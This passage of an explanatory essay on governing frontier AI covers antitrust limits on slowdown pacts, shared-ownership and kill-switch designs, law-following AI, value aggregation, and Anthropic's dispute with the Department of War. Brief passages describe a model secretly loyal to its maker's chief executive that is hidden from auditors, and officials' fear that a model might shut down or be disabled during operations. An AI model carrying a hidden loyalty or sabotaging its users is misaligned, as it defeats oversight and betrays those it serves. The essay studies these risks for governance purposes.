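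Antitrust law is an obstacle because competitors who agree to delay better products look much like a cartel that restricts supply. Felstead (2026) warned in June, in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, that the law might forbid even a verified pause. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver. The companies' public support for the same policy does not prove that they made an agreement, but the lawsuit gives them a reason to say less to one another.

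The Trump administration saw the request for an exemption as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which describes the exemption as broad, although Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks companies already have more legal room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. If so, they could begin with shared research and testing, and leave any agreement on pace to legislators.

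In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a race for market share is dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself, especially under the guidance of the company that is winning. Egalitarians have the same reason for concern, because if a few chief executives set the pace for everyone, they centralise one of the most important decisions about AI even though their companies stay separate. A slowdown could also preserve the leaders' advantage, unless smaller developers remained free to catch up. Legislators could set the same pace by law, and voters could then hold them responsible for it.

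No American law would bind Chinese developers. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke, in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reported that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. A channel for reporting incidents could prevent a misunderstanding from leading to war, but a pause would require much more, because each country would have to let the other check how its data centres were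 being used.

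## Shared control of a few powerful systems

If countries inspected one another's data centres, each could see how the others used AI but would have no say in what they built. Other designs would allow only a few of the most powerful systems and let many people share control of them. People could jointly own the developer, build limits into the AI, combine many people's values into its rules, or rely on institutions that already restrain one another.

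### Selling shares to the world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more ordinary companies develop AGI, that people anywhere in the world be able to buy their shares, and that the host country's government regulate them. The industry is already close to this, since investors can buy shares in Alphabet and Meta. The proposal is therefore partly an argument against nationalisation.

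In one version, a single American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. Foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could buy its shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country. All shares would pay a part of the profits, but each would carry one, 10 or 1,000 votes, depending on its class. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The company might sell the 10-vote shares only to citizens of countries that had agreed to rules for responsible AI, and reserve the 1,000-vote shares for its founders and other key parties.

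Shareholders and managers would decide what to build, and the government could forbid it. The most dangerous defector would be the government, which might seize the company once it became immensely valuable. To prevent this, Bostrom would spread the data centres over several countries and encourage powerful people everywhere to invest, so that a seizure would cost them money. He also suggests remote kill switches. Each participating country would hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, any six countries could shut the data centres down by withholding their messages, but five could not.

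These protections would work better against a slow expropriation through the courts than against a sudden one. Soldiers who occupied a data centre could try to remove its kill switch, and a government that had already copied the model could run it elsewhere. Bostrom also expects that if AI advances very fast, much will depend on the values and competence of the few people in key positions. Shareholders who vote once a year would have little influence on decisions that executives had to make within days.

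Bostrom compares open investment with three other models. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs for the American government, CERN is a physics laboratory that European governments run together, and Intelsat was a consortium of governments that built a global satellite network.

| Model for AGI | Who decides | What could stop a defector | Equality it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | One government | That country's courts, legislature and voters | An equal say for its citizens, if democratic control survives |
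| CERN | Member governments together | The other members, under a treaty | Equality among member states |
| Intelsat | Member governments, mostly in proportion to their investment and use | The treaty, and large majorities for some decisions | Some equality among states |
| Open global investment | Shareholders, within limits set by the host government | Property law, investors' interests, kill switches | An equal right to buy shares |

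The Manhattan Project is a poor precedent for democratic control. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about it, and Harry Truman, then vice-president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. An AGI laboratory modelled on CERN would be fairer to the rest of the world, but Bostrom thinks it would take a long time to set up, need huge public funding and have great difficulty keeping secrets with staff from so many countries.

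Intelsat comes closest to his proposal because its members earned a return on their investment. It also gave each country one vote in one of its two chambers, and power gradually shifted from the United States to other members. But the Soviet Union and its allies built a rival network, Intersputnik, and Intelsat eventually became a private company. None of the four models would by itself stop outsiders from building their own AGI.

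### Wider ownership or equality

Bostrom argues that open investment would be more equal than an American national project. He compares their Gini coefficients, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction f of the world's people share something equally and everyone else has none of it, the coefficient is

G = 1 − f

Americans make up 4.2 per cent of the world's population, so a project owned equally by all of them and by nobody else would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96. Bostrom estimates the coefficient for shareholdings worldwide at 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further.

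The advantage disappears if more countries join the public project. By the same formula, a project that belonged equally to its members' citizens would match the stock market's coefficient once it included between 8 and 10 per cent of humanity, roughly the combined population of the United States and the European Union. A coalition of countries with five billion of the world's eight billion people would have a coefficient of only 0.38.

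These figures also describe profits better than control. Suppose 90 per cent of AGI Corp's shares carry one vote each, 9 per cent carry 10 and 1 per cent carry 1,000. The owners of that last 1 per cent have 85 per cent of the votes. Even if every share carried one vote, someone with a million dollars to invest would have a thousand times the influence of someone with a thousand dollars.

Bostrom calls this inequity unfortunate but points out that people in poor countries would probably have even less influence over an American government project or a private company. Governments, charities and religious organisations could also buy shares on their behalf. He notes that three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest listed companies, and compares them to elected representatives. But a fund manager's clients count in proportion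 to their money, whereas citizens have one vote each.

Letting people buy shares on a market therefore widens ownership without creating equality. Someone who cares about the distribution of income can still welcome it as an improvement on a company with few owners. A relational egalitarian will see less progress, because people without shares would be subject to decisions that others had bought the right to make.

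AGI Corp could come closer to equality by giving every adult in the world one share that nobody could sell. Without the ban on selling, a few buyers could build up large holdings, as happened after Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992 and many sold them cheaply. But free shares would give up what Bostrom considers a main strength of his plan, that rich and powerful people have selfish reasons to support it.

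### Limits built into the AI

Who controls an AI matters less if it will not do certain things for anyone. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. They warn against "AI henchmen", agents loyal to their masters and indifferent to the law. A human henchman may hesitate for fear of prison, but an AI will not unless someone builds in a substitute for that fear. O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and consider this most urgent for agents that do the government's work.

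Under this design, legislators and judges decide what the AI may do. If a leader attempts a coup, the AI systems that have replaced soldiers and officials refuse to help. The design supports equality before the law, since these systems refuse an unlawful order whether it comes from a president or a clerk. It offers little protection if the leader can change the law or use lawful powers selectively against opponents.

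Anthropic asks more of Claude than obedience to the law. Its constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed, and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude should refuse even if Anthropic makes the request. To judge whether a bid for power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude must never help with the most extreme seizures of power, regardless of any argument or instruction.

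Anthropic wrote these rules and can rewrite them. It also wants Claude to accept correction and retraining, because an AI that resisted might be defending bad values. If the company's leaders engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping them but not deceive or sabotage them. Claude's refusals could therefore hinder a customer or a rogue employee, but not a company determined to remove those refusals through training. The version of the rules published in January 2026 also applies only to Claude's general models, and Anthropic said that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Armies, where a refusal could matter most, are likely to want specialised models.

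Cotra proposes two legal requirements that would bind the companies too. They would have to sell outsiders any model they use internally. They would also have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls to keep the chief executive from secretly changing that training. She also considered keeping several companies at the same level, but a tighter race would leave them less time for safety work, and the balance would be hard to arrange.

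The sales requirement would make access more equal, at least among people who can pay. It would end the exclusive access that makes a coup easier, but it would also spread dangerous abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to sell the unreleased models that worry many of their employees, or stop using them, so the rule could slow development. Legislators would also have to regulate prices and volumes. Otherwise a company could offer its best model at a price nobody would pay, or sell an hour of the model's time while running a million copies for itself.

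### Who verifies the limits

Cotra notes that both requirements need a third party to check that companies comply. Testing a model from outside would not be enough. Suppose a model is secretly loyal to its maker's chief executive but reveals this in response to only one prompt in a million. An auditor who tried 10,000 random prompts would have a 1 per cent chance of discovering the loyalty, and would need about three million for a 95 per cent chance. Auditors could search more efficiently if they could also inspect the model's weights and training records, which only the company can provide.

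The evaluators Amodei and Altman have invited into their companies might get such access, but they would depend on the goodwill of the people they were checking. A government agency could demand access by law, but it may answer to a head of state who wants loyal AI. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that the AI systems that replace officials may have no good way to act as whistleblowers.

An auditor that answers to only one of these parties is therefore unlikely to be enough. A legislature could appoint one auditor, the courts another and an allied country a third, and require all three to approve any change to the rules that a government's AI follows. A plotter would then have to corrupt or deceive all three. Requiring three approvals would also make it slower to fix a faulty model.

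### Combining many people's values

Even a perfectly verified list of refusals doesn't settle what an AI should do in all other cases. Under Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would act on the wishes that people would share after more thought. Everyone's wishes would count equally, but people would not have equal power, since nobody would vote and everyone would have to trust the AI's conclusions about what they would want. They could hardly prove those conclusions wrong.

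Voting keeps the decision with actual people, but majorities can contradict themselves. Suppose three groups of equal size are choosing when an AI should report a user's crime. The options are never, only with a court order, and whenever someone is in danger.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Never | Court order | Danger |
| B | Court order | Danger | Never |
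| C | Danger | Never | Court order |

Two of the three groups prefer "never" to "court order", two prefer "court order" to "danger", and two prefer "danger" to "never". If people vote on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of modest conditions unless one person's ranking always prevails.

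Votes can also let a large group ignore a small one. Polis, an online tool for public consultations, deals with this by looking for statements that different groups support. Participants agree or disagree with one another's statements but can't reply to them, and the software groups people who vote alike. One way to score a statement is to multiply its support in each group. Suppose 80 per cent of participants belong to one group and 20 per cent to another:

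| Support in large group | Support in small group | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.09 |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | 0.42 |

A simple majority vote favours the first statement, but the score favours the second. Using the score protects minorities, but it can also let a small group block a rule that most people want.

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, used Polis to let members of the public write rules for a language model. The 1,002 participants, all American, contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They fell into two groups that agreed on most statements but disagreed, for example, about whether AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights. The resulting rules overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a small model on each set. The two models were about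 equally capable, and the one trained on the public's rules showed less social bias in tests.

The exercise shows that a thousand strangers can write workable rules for an AI. It gave them little power, however, because Anthropic chose the method, trained the models and decided what to do with the results. People outside the United States had no say. Nobody could have stopped the company from ignoring the public. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights, to the model's constitution.

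### Many small local AIs

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, proposes many small AI systems, each looking after a particular place or community, to avoid having one set of values for everyone. Tang calls them *kami*, after the local spirits of Japanese Shinto. The kami of a river would help people care for the river and would have no authority over the forest next to it. Designers would cap each system's resources, set a date for it to shut down and require new democratic approval before it could take on another task. Local people would decide what counted as harm and could correct the system. Temporary bodies would handle larger problems, with no permanent ruler above them.

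Tang's evidence comes from public consultation in Taiwan. In a national assembly on fake investment advertisements that used celebrities' faces, a package of measures won more than 85 per cent support across party lines, and parliament passed the necessary amendments within months. Public trust in the government also rose from 9 per cent in 2014 to over 70 per cent in 2020. Tang rightly gives consultation only part of the credit, since voters also replaced the government in 2016. Taiwan's experience is good evidence that people can agree on rules for advertisements, but we can learn little from it about whether small AIs could restrain a superintelligence.

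Critics fear that an AI with unlimited ambitions would outgrow those with modest ones. Tang accepts that this could happen where attack is easier than defence, and therefore wants society to develop defensive technologies that make cooperation the safer strategy. Another critic asked what would happen if a community used its AI to inflict extreme suffering on its own members. The victims have no protection unless neighbouring communities may intervene, but then somebody has to decide when, and that authority could grow. Tang's design supports people's equal standing within each community, but it also requires some shared law above the communities and someone to enforce it.

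### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Some checks on AI developers already exist inside the companies. Anthropic divides control between two groups, according to Fortune's description of its filing to go public in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock, so they have no shares of their own to protect. The seven co-founders, through a jointly owned company, hold a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

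Public shareholders will get a claim on the profits but almost no control, however many shares they buy. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and they can do so without losing any votes. Their control ends only after the number of founders in the joint company has stayed below three for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment could change it.

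This arrangement protects the company's mission from investors who want faster profits, and a board chosen by the trust could restrain a reckless chief executive. It does much less for equality, because the public does not elect the trustees and the founders' pledge would spread wealth but not power. If the founders and the trustees agreed on a harmful course, only someone outside the company could stop them.

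### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company can also check a government. In autumn 2025 the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

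On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would either use emergency powers to make it supply Claude without restrictions or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. The company refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to defence.

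The government's best argument was about accountability, since voters can dismiss a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which supported the government in court, said that a company may decline the government's business but cannot become part of military systems and then keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Officials also argued that they could no longer trust Anthropic because it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

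Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. The company sued because it considered the blacklisting a punishment for its views. It had to bring two cases because Hegseth had designated it under two laws.

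Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and denied it a fair procedure. The department tested each new Claude model before using it, and Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. Officials also did not behave as if they feared sabotage. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under-secretaries wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

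A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found the designation reasonable, rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger that an "overly constrained" model might shut down during an operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

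Even if Anthropic won its case completely, the department would not have to use Claude. By June, the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk, and a government lawyer said it planned to complete the move by the end of September (Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*). Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the designation.

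Stead and Hobbs call the dispute a warning shot for how AI could concentrate power. The dispute also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. Anthropic's restrictions were only clauses in a contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the department used Claude, so they depended on the department's willingness to honor them. Hegseth also told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of the ban.

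A coup that needs ten military units can fail if one of them refuses to take part. A government that needs only one AI supplier can be stopped only if every supplier refuses. If each of four suppliers independently had a 50 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all four would refuse would be about 6 per cent. Compared with a monopoly, competition therefore makes it harder for any company to dominate a government, but easier for the government to find another supplier if one refuses on ethical grounds.

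The phrase "all lawful uses" also misleadingly suggests law-following AI. Under the department's terms, officials would judge for themselves whether an order was lawful, and the AI would carry it out. A law-following AI would refuse an illegal order even if officials considered it lawful. But it would still conduct any mass surveillance that the law allowed, which was one of the uses Anthropic wanted to prevent. Congress could decide whether the military may use AI for surveillance of Americans or for autonomous killing. Any limits it set would bind every supplier and every secretary of war, and voters could change them.
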